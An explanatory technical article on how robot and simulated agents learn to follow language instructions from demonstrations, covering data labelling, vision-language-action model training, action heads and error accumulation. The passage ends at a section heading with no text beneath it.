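# Learning to follow instructions from demonstrations, and judging whether the agent succeeded

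## Policies, demonstrations, instructions and rewards

In robotics and research on simulated agents, instruction following is the problem of building a machine that acts on requests in ordinary language, such as "open the drawer" or "grab the blue cup". Most of these machines learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and movements, and someone labels the recording in words. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar words. Judging whether the machine followed an instruction causes many of the field's difficulties, because a short instruction leaves most of the task unstated.

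Suppose a table holds two cups and a plate, and a person tells a robot arm to "put the cup near the plate". The request doesn't specify which cup to move, whether "near" means touching, within a hand's width or anywhere on that side of the table, or whether the arm may drag the cup or tip it over on the way. A person would usually just move a cup, but a programmer writing a test for success would have to settle all of these points beforehand and then handle every other way of phrasing the request. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used nearly the same example, a request "to set a cup down near you", to illustrate everyday behaviour that nobody knows how to score with a formula.

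### The basic terms

An *observation*, $o$, is the data from the agent's sensors at one moment. The two-armed robot in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) observes images from three cameras and the current positions of its joints and grippers. An *action*, $a$, is a command to the agent's body. The same robot receives joint positions and gripper commands 50 times a second. In a simulated world, an action may be a mouse movement or a key press. A *trajectory* is a sequence of alternating observations and actions, $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T)$.

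An observation contains only what the agent's sensors detect, so it can leave out part of the environment's true state. If the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of a cup, the cup is missing from the observation but is still on the table. Notation can obscure this difference. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) use $s$, the usual symbol for the true state, but explain that it stands only for the robot's own sensor readings.

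A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In its plain form, $\pi(a \mid o)$, it gives the probability of each action for a given observation. That is too little for the table with the cups, since the same camera image fits "put the cup near the plate" and "put the plate on the shelf". Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, make the point with a robot that picks things out of a bin: without a target object, what should it retrieve? Earlier systems supplied the missing information as a numerical code for the target, or as a photograph of the desired end state, and neither is convenient for someone standing in a kitchen. An *instruction-conditioned policy* takes the instruction $\ell$ as a further input and becomes $\pi(a \mid o, \ell)$. (Many current policies take in several past observations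 and put out a short run of actions at once, which engineers call an action chunk. The idea is the same.)

A *demonstration* is a trajectory that an expert produced while carrying out a task, usually a person operating the robot by remote control. A *rollout* is a trajectory that the trained policy produces on its own from some starting state. In a rollout the policy's earlier actions determine what it observes later, which the probability of a whole trajectory makes visible:

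$$\rho_\pi(\tau) = p(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

Here the policy supplies the factor $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$, and the world, with its friction and its slippery cups, supplies the factor after it. (The formula assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant about the past, a simplification that Amin and colleagues acknowledge and that is common in robotics.)

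A *reward*, $r_t$, is a numerical score for behaviour at step $t$, and training can increase it. The *return* of a trajectory, $R(\tau)$, is the sum of its rewards.

### Copying an expert or maximising a reward

With these terms there are two basic ways to train a policy. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the action that the expert took at each recorded moment. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, scores the result, and adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho_\pi}[R(\tau)]$. Behaviour cloning needs recordings and no reward. Reinforcement learning needs a reward and, in principle, no recordings. (Inverse reinforcement learning draws on both, in that it infers a reward from the demonstrations.)

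Imitation is useful when people cannot write down the reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that rewards are hard to design, that an optimiser can exploit a badly designed one in undesirable ways, and that showing the robot what to do is sometimes easier or safer than encoding the task. Designing rewards is much harder when the agent has to follow language instructions, because one policy has to serve an open-ended set of tasks. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2021) collected 778,808 different instructions from people playing together in a simulated house. The team judged it infeasible to program rewards for such a wide range of requests, especially because whether a request has been satisfied is often a matter of opinion.

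People could do the scoring instead, but an untrained agent would rarely succeed, so their scores would provide little information. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) calculates that if the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a human evaluator must watch about a thousand trials to see one success. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. At a success rate of one in a thousand, it carries about 0.011 bits.

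The group adds a second argument, from a known result in reinforcement learning called the performance difference lemma. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy, $V$ the average return, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the return that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on in its own way. Then

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_s \pi^*(s) \sum_a \big(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

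where $\pi^*(s)$ measures how often the expert is in situation $s$. The gap between expert and agent thus depends on what the agent would do in the situations the expert frequents. An agent that starts with random movements hardly ever reaches them: an arm that has never gripped a cup gets no feedback on where to set one down. If the agent's action probabilities match the expert's in those situations, every term is zero, and that match is what imitation aims for. In practice the match is approximate, and the factor $Q^\pi$ shows why that can be expensive. A small mismatch costs a lot if it leads somewhere from which the agent cannot recover.

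The group therefore proposed to train the agent by imitation first and to add human scores once it behaves sensibly often enough to be worth scoring. Imitation worked fairly well. In 2021, DeepMind's team trained an agent called MIA on nearly three years' worth of recorded play, without any reward. MIA succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people who were not trying to make it fail.

### Where imitation still needs a standard of success

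Even when training uses no reward, someone has to decide what counts as success in order to choose the training data. An operator may fumble the cup twice before placing it beside the plate, and whether that recording belongs in the training set depends on how the resulting policy performs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses this idea in CUPID, a selection method that traces the successes and failures of a policy's rollouts back to the demonstrations that influenced them, which requires someone to have labelled the rollouts first.

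Some methods need fewer resources because they look only at the recordings, for instance at their length or diversity. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several on simulated tasks, each with 300 successful demonstrations from operators of differing skill. On one task, fitting a square nut over a peg, training on the shortest half gave 76.5% success, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for the full set. The quarter that one diversity measure rated highest gave 41.7%, far below three random quarters (59.8% to 62.5%). The apparent benefit of selecting data can also depend on how the trained policies are evaluated. Keeping the shortest three-quarters of the data seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. The researchers then changed the number of rollouts, the random seed for the evaluation, and which checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) they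 reported. With the same three training seeds, the selected data now gave 79.5% success, against 80.5% for the full set.

Two finished policies can be compared by how well they predict the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations, but the better predictor may not succeed more often. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested this with four kinds of policy on a pick-and-place task, using a low-cost arm and 930 real rollouts. Within each kind, policies with lower prediction error tended to succeed more often, though the number of training demonstrations predicted success equally well. Between kinds, the ranking reversed, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. This is one task on one arm, but DeepMind's team had seen the same problem with MIA, where some changes to the network improved its predictions but worsened its behaviour.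 *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a plausible reason. The imitation loss scores each action separately, whereas success depends on hundreds of actions in a row, each starting from wherever the previous one left the robot. A fair comparison therefore requires running the policies and judging whether each rollout succeeded.

Training a policy to outdo its teachers also requires a standard of success. Amin and colleagues point out that pure imitation can at best match the demonstrations. To go further, they had people label each episode a success or a failure, and they turned the labels into a reward. Each step before the end subtracts one point, and a failed episode receives a large penalty at the end, so the quickest success has the highest return. Training with this reward, together with human corrections during the robot's attempts, more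 than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved the failures. For the labels to work, someone had to define success. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds and left the collar facing up.

DeepMind's 2022 study did something similar in simulation, on instructions close to the one about the cup ("put" one named object "next to" another). Imitation alone stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. The team then added a reward from a model of human judgement, and the success rate about doubled. It had trained this model on about five million marks that people placed in recordings wherever the agent moved closer to the goal or further from it.

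### From 2020 to 2026

Language-conditioned imitation took roughly its present form around 2020. Stepputtis and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a cup and pour from it, with 84% success on synthetic instructions and 64% on instructions that people phrased freely. Lynch and Sermanet trained a policy on unscripted play with simulated objects, and needed language labels for less than 1% of the recordings. The larger change came in July 2023 with Google's RT-2, which Lee (2026) describes in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google took a vision-language model, a network already trained on text and images from the web, and trained it further on more than 130,000 demonstrations that people had recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. RT-2 outputs actions as strings of numbers, much as a language model outputs words. When researchers told the robot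 to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it moved the can towards her photograph, although she did not appear in the robot data. Google called this design a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) became the standard, and most still learn mainly by supervised imitation, according to *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026). *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes them as mostly reactive, because they map images and an instruction straight to actions without predicting the results. A *world-action model* learns to predict future video as well as actions. Some designs generate the video first and then work out the movements that would produce it, so a mistake in the predicted video can carry over into the movements (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, *From World Models to World Action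 Models*, 2026). Others, such as the early model GR-1, learn from video prediction but need to produce only actions when they run, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). By autumn 2026, companies known for image and video generation were publishing world-action models for anyone to download, including Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) and Runway's *Praxis-1*. For *OpenWAM* (2026), Yu, Yuan and colleagues at Stanford trained a video model on more than 10,000 hours of video before adding robot control. With this training, the version that generates video first improved from 68.4% to 97.8% success on a set of long simulated tasks. Results are weaker in less controlled settings, where *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Chen, 2026) found that existing world-action models frequently predict the wrong motion and then carry out the wrong action.

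## How demonstrations are paired with instructions

To train an instruction-conditioned policy, researchers need pairs $(\tau, \ell)$ of a recording and a sentence that fits it. They can choose the sentence before the operator moves the robot, ask people to describe the recording afterwards, or have a model write or rewrite the description. These methods differ in cost and in the errors they introduce.

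### Giving the instruction first

In the simplest arrangement, a researcher lists tasks and an operator performs each one many times. Labeling takes little effort because one sentence serves for every repetition, but the language stays narrow. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) found that RT-1, a large Google dataset of kitchen-robot demonstrations, has 577 different sentences built from 49 words, including "jalapeno" and "7up". Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineVLA*, count 87,212 trajectories in RT-1, so the average sentence covers about 150 of them. RT-1's operators often "pick" a banana but never "move" one. Negations and conditions were rare in all the datasets that Wanna and colleagues examined (under 2% of commands), so a policy would hardly ever be trained on a request for "the apple that is not rotten".

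DeepMind had people invent requests to get more variety. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, two players share a simulated room of toys and furniture, which a program rearranges for every episode. One player, the *setter*, receives a prompt, such as to ask the other player to bring an object, and sometimes a hint, such as to refer to objects by colour. The setter looks around the room, makes up a request that fits the prompt, and types it into a chat. The other player, the *solver*, carries it out. With 24 prompts and up to ten hints, the team recorded 610,608 episodes containing 320,144 different setter messages. Setters took 26 seconds on average to pose a task, and solvers took 28 seconds to complete it.

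The team kept these roles in the larger Playhouse, which has several rooms and five-minute episodes with about four instructions each. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* explains that setters had prompts because players left to themselves might fall into a few habits, and would take for granted simple skills, such as identifying an object, that an agent has to learn. Fixed scripts would require researchers to foresee every kind of request. The team therefore mixed prompted requests with free-form ones, which only had to be similar to the prompted ones in the setter's judgement. One setter asked the solver to use any object to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled near the clock.

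Each episode occupies two people, so the nearly three years of play (275,676 training episodes and 34,399 test episodes) took nearly six years of human time. (DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports more than 25 years, but that covers the whole project, including people's sessions with trained agents.) In return, the wording varies far more than in RT-1. The episodes contain roughly 1.2 million instructions, nearly two-thirds of them distinct.

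An instruction given before a demonstration may not describe what the solver then does. In one episode, the setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard that was also beside the table. The team counted the episode as a success, which seems fair because the instruction fits both objects. If the solver had dropped the keyboard or lifted a lamp, the instruction would have been a false label, and only someone watching the recording could have noticed.

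### Describing the behaviour afterwards

Hindsight labelling starts from the recording, so the person writing the sentence already knows what happened. Lynch and Sermanet used it on about seven hours of play, in which operators moved a simulated robot arm around a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. Nobody gave the operators a list of tasks. The method has three steps:

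1. A program cuts the recording into about ten million overlapping windows of one to two seconds and takes the last camera image in each window as its goal. This label is free, and it is always correct, because the robot did arrive at that image.
2. The researchers draw 10,000 windows at random. Annotators watch each one as a looping clip beside its first and last frames, and type one sentence saying how to get from start to finish.
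3. A single policy trains on both sets. One encoder turns a goal image $g$ into a vector, another turns a sentence $\ell$ into a vector of the same size, and the policy receives only the vector.

Training minimises the average of two imitation losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,g)}\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid o_t, f_{\text{image}}(g)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\ell)}\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid o_t, f_{\text{text}}(\ell)\big)\Big)$$

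The policy learns most of its arm control from the image term, which has far more examples. The text term links words to movements that the policy is learning anyway. After training, people direct the robot with sentences alone.

The resulting policy succeeded on 68.6% of free-form instructions covering 18 tasks, about as often as a policy given goal images (66.4%). A policy trained only on labelled demonstrations, 100 per task, succeeded on 20.0%. Part of that gap arose because there was less demonstration data than play data, about an hour and a half in total. When Lynch and Sermanet cut the play data to the same length, success fell to 47.1%, still more than double the rate with demonstrations.

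The 10,000 labelled windows are 0.1% of all windows, but the saving in labels is smaller than that percentage implies because the windows overlap heavily. At one to two seconds each, they total between three and six hours, and if drawn at random would cover between a third and a little over half of the seven hours of video. About three-quarters of the test sentences also occurred in the training data, which helped the agent. On some 15,000 instructions rephrased with synonyms absent from training, it succeeded 37.6% of the time, while a version that processed instructions with a pretrained language model succeeded 60.2% of the time.

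Annotators also need to know how much detail to give. Lynch and Sermanet told theirs to describe only the main actions, as they would when instructing another person, so "open the drawer" was better than a description of where the hand goes. They asked for one sentence per clip, because asking for several would have meant labelling fewer clips on the same budget. The labels still ranged from "do nothing" to "slightly close your hand".

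Even a careful annotator has to choose among many true sentences. Suppose that on the table with two cups and a plate, a blue cup stands at the left edge, a red cup at the right edge and the plate in the middle. An operator moves the blue cup to a spot beside the plate. All five labels below are true of the recording. Now suppose that someone swaps the cups and pushes the plate to the back of the table:

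| Label for the recording | What would satisfy it in the rearranged scene |
|---|---|
| "Put a cup near the plate" | Either cup goes to the back, beside the plate |
| "Put the blue cup near the plate" | The blue cup goes to the back |
| "Put the left-hand cup near the plate" | The red cup goes to the back |
| "Move the blue cup to the middle of the table" | The blue cup goes to the middle, away from the plate |
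| "Clear the left edge of the table" | The red cup goes anywhere except the left edge |

Nothing in the recording favors any one of the five over the others. Other recordings are needed to tell them apart, such as one in which the operator moves the blue cup from the right-hand side. An instruction given beforehand has the same weakness, although in that case the operator was at least acting on that particular sentence. The problem hardly arose on Lynch and Sermanet's desk, which had only one loose block, so "pick up the object" could refer only to that block.

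### Labels that models write

Human annotation is slow, and models now write many of the instructions. In the simplest case, a model only corrects existing ones. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to fix instructions such as "palce dishes in the dish rack" without changing their meaning. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) generates more labels from existing demonstrations. A vision-language model takes the original instruction and the opening scene as input, proposes sub-tasks, cuts the video to match them, and writes varied instructions that mention properties of the objects. Policies trained on the expanded data did better on unseen tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The risk is that a cut in the wrong place pairs a sensible instruction with the wrong movement.

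Hu and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, to write much more detailed descriptions. They began with 972,247 trajectories from ten public datasets, grouped near-duplicates by comparing the movements, and kept 47,159. The model then used frames from each recording to draft a step-by-step account, including which arm moved, where it touched the object, which way it turned, and whether it slipped. People checked every draft against the video. The average label grew from 9.3 words to 96.8.

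The drafts needed checking. On 1,030 questions about robot videos, Qwen3.5-Plus answered 55.9% correctly, and the best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5.4, answered 60.2%. Questions about where and how the gripper made contact were among the harder ones for Qwen3.5-Plus (49.4%). These scores probably understate the quality of the drafts, because the question writers targeted points where a model's description and the human correction disagreed. In a separate test, the models wrote descriptions with and without seeing the original instruction. All of them scored lower without it, one by 11 points, so some of the detail in their descriptions may come from the instruction rather than the video.

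On a real two-armed robot, policies trained on an equal mix of short and detailed labels scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 54.4 for detailed labels only and 49.9 for short labels only. Hu and colleagues suggest that short labels preserve the goal and resemble what users type, while detailed ones explain choices that would otherwise look arbitrary. Some of the gain may also come from a change in which movements appear most often in training because, as they describe their data, the short labels cover all the trajectories and the detailed ones cover only the selected few.

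Models can also label a policy's own attempts. A rollout that fails at its instruction has usually accomplished something else, so it can serve as a successful example of a different instruction. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to infer which instruction the rollout satisfied, as a constrained judgement instead of an open-ended caption. On simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, this matched the final performance of a standard reinforcement learning method with about a fifth of the rollouts. A mistaken judgement is harmful because it rewards the policy for something it did not do.

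A model can also play the setter and write the request before anyone acts. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's team trained setter models to imitate human setters, then trained solvers on the models' requests. These solvers did as well with people as solvers trained on replayed human requests. This approach is difficult because the setter model's requests must make sense, be possible in the room, and vary enough to be worth practising.

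### What the large collections contain

Open X-Embodiment pools datasets from many laboratories and has about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. Nearly all of them are successes, because the laboratories were recording behaviour for policies to copy and had little reason to collect failures. Lee and colleagues gave every demonstration they took from Open X-Embodiment the top score. Training a model to recognise failure also requires examples of failure, so they created some by pairing successful recordings with the wrong instructions.

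Some developers now keep failures in the training data and label them. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) train on poor demonstrations and the robot's own failed attempts alongside good demonstrations. Annotators describe each segment in detail, rate the quality of each episode from 1 to 5, and mark the segments that contain a mistake. The researchers argue that without these labels a policy would blend good and bad ways of doing the task. The labels let a user ask for top quality and no mistakes. Physical Intelligence, the company behind *π0.7*, also adds goal images, because it is hard to describe in words what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like or how to grip a fridge handle. In training, the goal image can be the last frame of the segment, the same annotation-free label that Lynch and Sermanet used. When the robot is working, that frame doesn't exist yet, so a separate model generates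 a goal image from the instruction and the current camera images.

The collections are also repetitive. The laboratories behind Open X-Embodiment built their datasets for their own experiments, and as Wanna and colleagues point out, new props and new tasks cost money. It is cheaper to set up one scene and record the same task again and again. Lee and colleagues took at most 1,200 episodes from each dataset for this reason. The ten datasets that Hu and colleagues combined, several of them released in 2025, vary widely in this respect:

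| Dataset | Trajectories | Tasks | Trajectories per task | Words per original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMIND 2.0 | 258,786 | 723 | 358 | 6.6 |
| DROID | 152,986 | 43,026 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Galaxea | 113,000 | 19,627 | 6 | 4.7 |
| RoboCOIN | 104,857 | 807 | 130 | 16.1 |
| RT-1 | 87,212 | 599 | 146 | 6.8 |
| RH20T | 82,894 | 147 | 564 | 7.9 |
| RoboMIND 1.0 | 73,909 | 436 | 170 | 8.6 |
| BridgeData V2 | 53,192 | 19,974 | 3 | 10.1 |
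| BC-Z | 39,350 | 104 | 378 | 5.2 |
| RDT | 6,061 | 296 | 20 | 16.9 |

Of the ten datasets, DROID, Galaxea and BridgeData V2 contain a third of the trajectories but 96% of the tasks. The other seven average 210 trajectories per task, though some of this difference may come from how each dataset counts tasks. When a scene always appears with the same task, a policy can infer what to do from the camera image without the instruction.

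By contrast, *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each simulated scene with six to twelve different instructions, all starting from exactly the same state, so the image alone does not reveal the task. A vision-language model writes a program that carries out every instruction, and revises it after watching the results. The simulator provides the labels for contact, path and timing, so annotators don't have to guess them from video. A single failed instruction disqualifies the whole scene, and only 566 of 1,006 candidate scenes passed. For the task of placing a bottle, the pass rate was 22%. The final dataset contains 4,242 demonstrations of eight tasks.

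## How the policy is trained to act

Each moment in a recording becomes one training example, which consists of the sensor data at that moment, the instruction paired with the recording, and the movements the operator made next. If the robot receives 50 commands a second, a 30-second recording of someone putting a cup near a plate yields about 1,500 examples, all with the same instruction.

### From camera image to motor command

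π0.7, the vision-language-action model that Ai and colleagues built, has about five billion parameters. Four billion are in its *backbone*, Google's vision-language model Gemma 3. Another 860 million are in its *action expert*, a smaller network that produces the movements. A training example passes through them in five steps:

1. A vision encoder turns the images from up to four cameras into *tokens*, which are lists of numbers that the network can process. Up to six earlier frames per camera go in as well, but the encoder compresses them, so the number of tokens stays the same.
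2. The words of the instruction become tokens too, and so do the positions of the robot's joints.
3. The backbone combines the tokens. Each of its layers updates a token with information from others, so the token for "cup" can take in information from the parts of the image that show cups.
4. The action expert, which has access to the backbone's internal results, outputs the next 50 commands, or one second of movement.
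5. A loss function measures how far the output is from what the operator did, and training changes the parameters to reduce the loss.

When the robot works on its own, it carries out only the first 15 or 25 of the 50 commands in each chunk before switching to a new chunk based on fresh images. The robot keeps moving while the new chunk is computed, so the researchers simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training.

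Other designs pass less information between the two networks. Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, add one special token after the instruction and pass only that token's vectors to the part that produces actions. In their tests, this worked better on unfamiliar tasks than giving that part access to every layer of the backbone.

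### Why the action head matters

Behaviour cloning minimises an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o_t,\,\ell,\,a_{t:t+H})\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the operator's next $H$ actions. The loss is small when the policy gives those actions a high probability. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Computing the loss requires a probability distribution over movements, which the network's *action head* represents (in π0.7, the action expert).

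A poor choice of head can ruin a policy even if the data are perfect. Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and the cup. Half of the operators pass it on the left, which we can write as $-1$, and half on the right, $+1$. The simplest head outputs a single number $\mu$, and training minimises its squared distance from the recorded action. (This is the behaviour-cloning loss for a bell curve of fixed width centred on $\mu$.) The average loss is

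$$\tfrac12(\mu+1)^2 + \tfrac12(\mu-1)^2 = \mu^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at $\mu = 0$, so the arm hits the vase. No operator ever did that, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because their average would still be 0. The head has to be able to represent two separate peaks. Most current policies do this in one of two ways.

**Discrete action tokens.** Engineers can divide the range of each movement into intervals, or bins, and treat each bin as a word. The network then predicts actions the way a language model predicts text, with the cross-entropy loss

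$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k}, o_t, \ell),$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th token of the recorded action. In the vase example, the loss is smallest when the "left" bin and the "right" bin each have a probability of 50%. Sampling then picks one of them, and the arm goes around the vase.

RT-2 output each movement as a string of numbers. In Lee's example, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", the numbers 128, 91 and 241 are the coordinates the gripper should move to, the next three are angles, and 217 is how far the gripper should open. After the robot moved a few inches, the model produced a new string from a new image, often dozens of times per task.

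Predicting actions as tokens can be slow and imprecise. At seven numbers per step, a chunk of 50 steps would take 350 tokens if the network wrote out each number separately. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) shortens the sequence with FAST, which compresses a whole chunk of movement into fewer tokens. Bins also limit how finely a policy can move. For instance, dividing the range from $-1$ to $1$ into 51 equal bins makes each one about 0.04 wide.

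**Flow matching.** The alternative is to start from random numbers and turn them gradually into a movement. In training, the computer takes a recorded chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, picks a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the operator's movement. The network receives the mixture, the time, the images and the instruction, and predicts the direction from the noise to the movement:

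$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o_t, \ell) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

To produce an action, the robot's computer draws fresh noise and takes a few small steps in the predicted direction. π0.7 uses five.

This loss is also a squared error, so it may seem surprising that the arm doesn't hit the vase again. The reason is that the network averages only over movements compatible with the mixture it has received. At the start, the noise contains no information about left or right, and the prediction does point to the average. Later, the mixture itself leans to one side. For the vase, with noise from a standard bell curve, the best possible prediction at a value $x$ is

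$$v(x,\tau) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big) - x}{1-\tau}.$$

If the noise happens to be 0.5, five steps of 0.2 give these values:

| Time $\tau$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The value drifts towards the vase, hesitates, and ends at $+1$. Starting from $-0.5$, it ends at $-1$. Noise very close to 0 is still a problem with so few steps: about one draw in 75 ends nearer to the vase than to either path. (Diffusion, which several robot policies use instead, also turns noise into actions step by step.)

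### Training the two parts together

The backbone has already been trained on a large amount of text and images, but the action expert usually starts from random parameters. Training both together can damage the backbone. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, argue that an untrained action expert first learns to predict movements from the images alone, because a recording contains many different images but only one instruction. The resulting corrections pass back into the backbone and degrade what it had learned about language.

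Black and colleagues first train the whole model on discrete tokens, then add a flow-matching action expert. In π0.7, both losses apply at once, but corrections from the action expert are blocked before they reach the backbone, which learns only from discrete tokens. *APT* instead trains the action expert on images and movements without language, then adds the instructions.

The *APT* experiments compare these choices on a simulated pick-and-place task. With unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, ordinary joint training gave 34% success. Blocking the corrections gave 40%, training the action expert beforehand gave 58%, and doing both gave 62%. With unfamiliar containers, however, blocking alone lowered success from 66% to 40%.

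The other training data also affects the backbone. Lin and colleagues trained 89 policies and ran them in about 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts. Training on robot data alone weakened the backbone's understanding of images and text. Adding questions about images, descriptions of movements and recordings from other robots restored it and improved success on unfamiliar tasks. Adding discrete action tokens to their flow-matching policy brought no statistically significant benefit. This suggests that the tokens aren't useful as merely an extra training signal, but it doesn't contradict the design of π0.7, where they are the backbone's only training signal from robot actions.

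### Errors that accumulate

If a policy has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and one error ruins the attempt, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. On a robot that receives 50 commands a second, 100 steps take two seconds.

Most errors on a real table are less final than that, but one error makes the next more likely. If the gripper drifts two centimetres to the left, the camera image may no longer resemble anything in the demonstrations, because the operators never let the gripper drift that far. The policy's predictions are less reliable on unfamiliar images, so the gripper may drift further.

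Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell described how bad this can get in a theorem from 2010. Let $\epsilon$ now be the chance of an error at a step when the robot is in a situation that the expert would also have reached, and let each wrong step cost 1. In the worst case, every step after the first error is wrong too. An error at step $t$ of $T$ then costs $T - t + 1$, and the expected cost $C$ of the policy exceeds the expert's by at most

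$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \epsilon\, T^2 .$$

The bound grows with the square of the task's length. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a policy that never recovers is off course for an average of 4.9 steps out of 100, but 18.8 out of 200, nearly four times as many. A policy that recovers at once is off course for an average of 0.1 steps out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200. So a robot's ability to recover can matter more than its error rate.

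One remedy is for the robot to decide less often. If it carries out 25 commands per chunk, 100 steps take four decisions, and at a 1% error rate per decision the chance of success would be 96%. The real figure would be lower, because a longer chunk offers more opportunities for error. The robot also reacts more slowly. If the cup slips just after a chunk begins, the arm carries on as planned for up to half a second.

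Another remedy is to collect expert actions in the situations that the policy itself gets into. In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger. The policy acts, an expert notes the right action for each situation it reached, and the policy trains on the old and new data together. This repeats several times. If the expert could make up for any single error at a cost of at most $u$ steps, the extra cost grows roughly like $u\epsilon T$, in proportion to the task's length instead of its square. (Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the policy's own situations.)

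People find it hard to say which joint commands they would have sent to an arm they weren't controlling, so robotics laboratories usually let the operator take over when the policy starts to fail, and record the correction. The training data for π0.7 include such interventions, together with the robot's own attempts from earlier evaluations. In one comparison, a model trained without those attempts did worse on every task, including making espresso and folding laundry. The attempts probably helped partly by showing the model how to recover from mistakes. But some came from policies that reinforcement learning had already improved, so π0.7 also had better behavior to copy.

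More recent theory is less pessimistic about plain behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses policies trained with the logarithmic loss above, whereas the older analysis counted wrong actions. For $n$ demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, it proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}, \mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

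The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance between the policy's and the expert's probability distributions over whole trajectories, a measure of how much the two differ. The number of steps doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If the expert is deterministic and each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, the policy's success rate is lower than the expert's by at most a constant times this distance, however long the task takes.

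This result is compatible with the 37% calculation, which holds the error rate per step fixed. A longer demonstration also contains more labelled actions, and in this setting they lower the error rate enough to offset the extra steps. The result assumes that the set of candidate policies includes the expert's and doesn't grow with the length of the task. It also assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, unlike the operators who pass the vase on either side. With few demonstrations, the bound can be too loose to be useful. The theory shows that errors don't have to accumulate quadratically, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular robot will stay on course.

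### MIA and what followed

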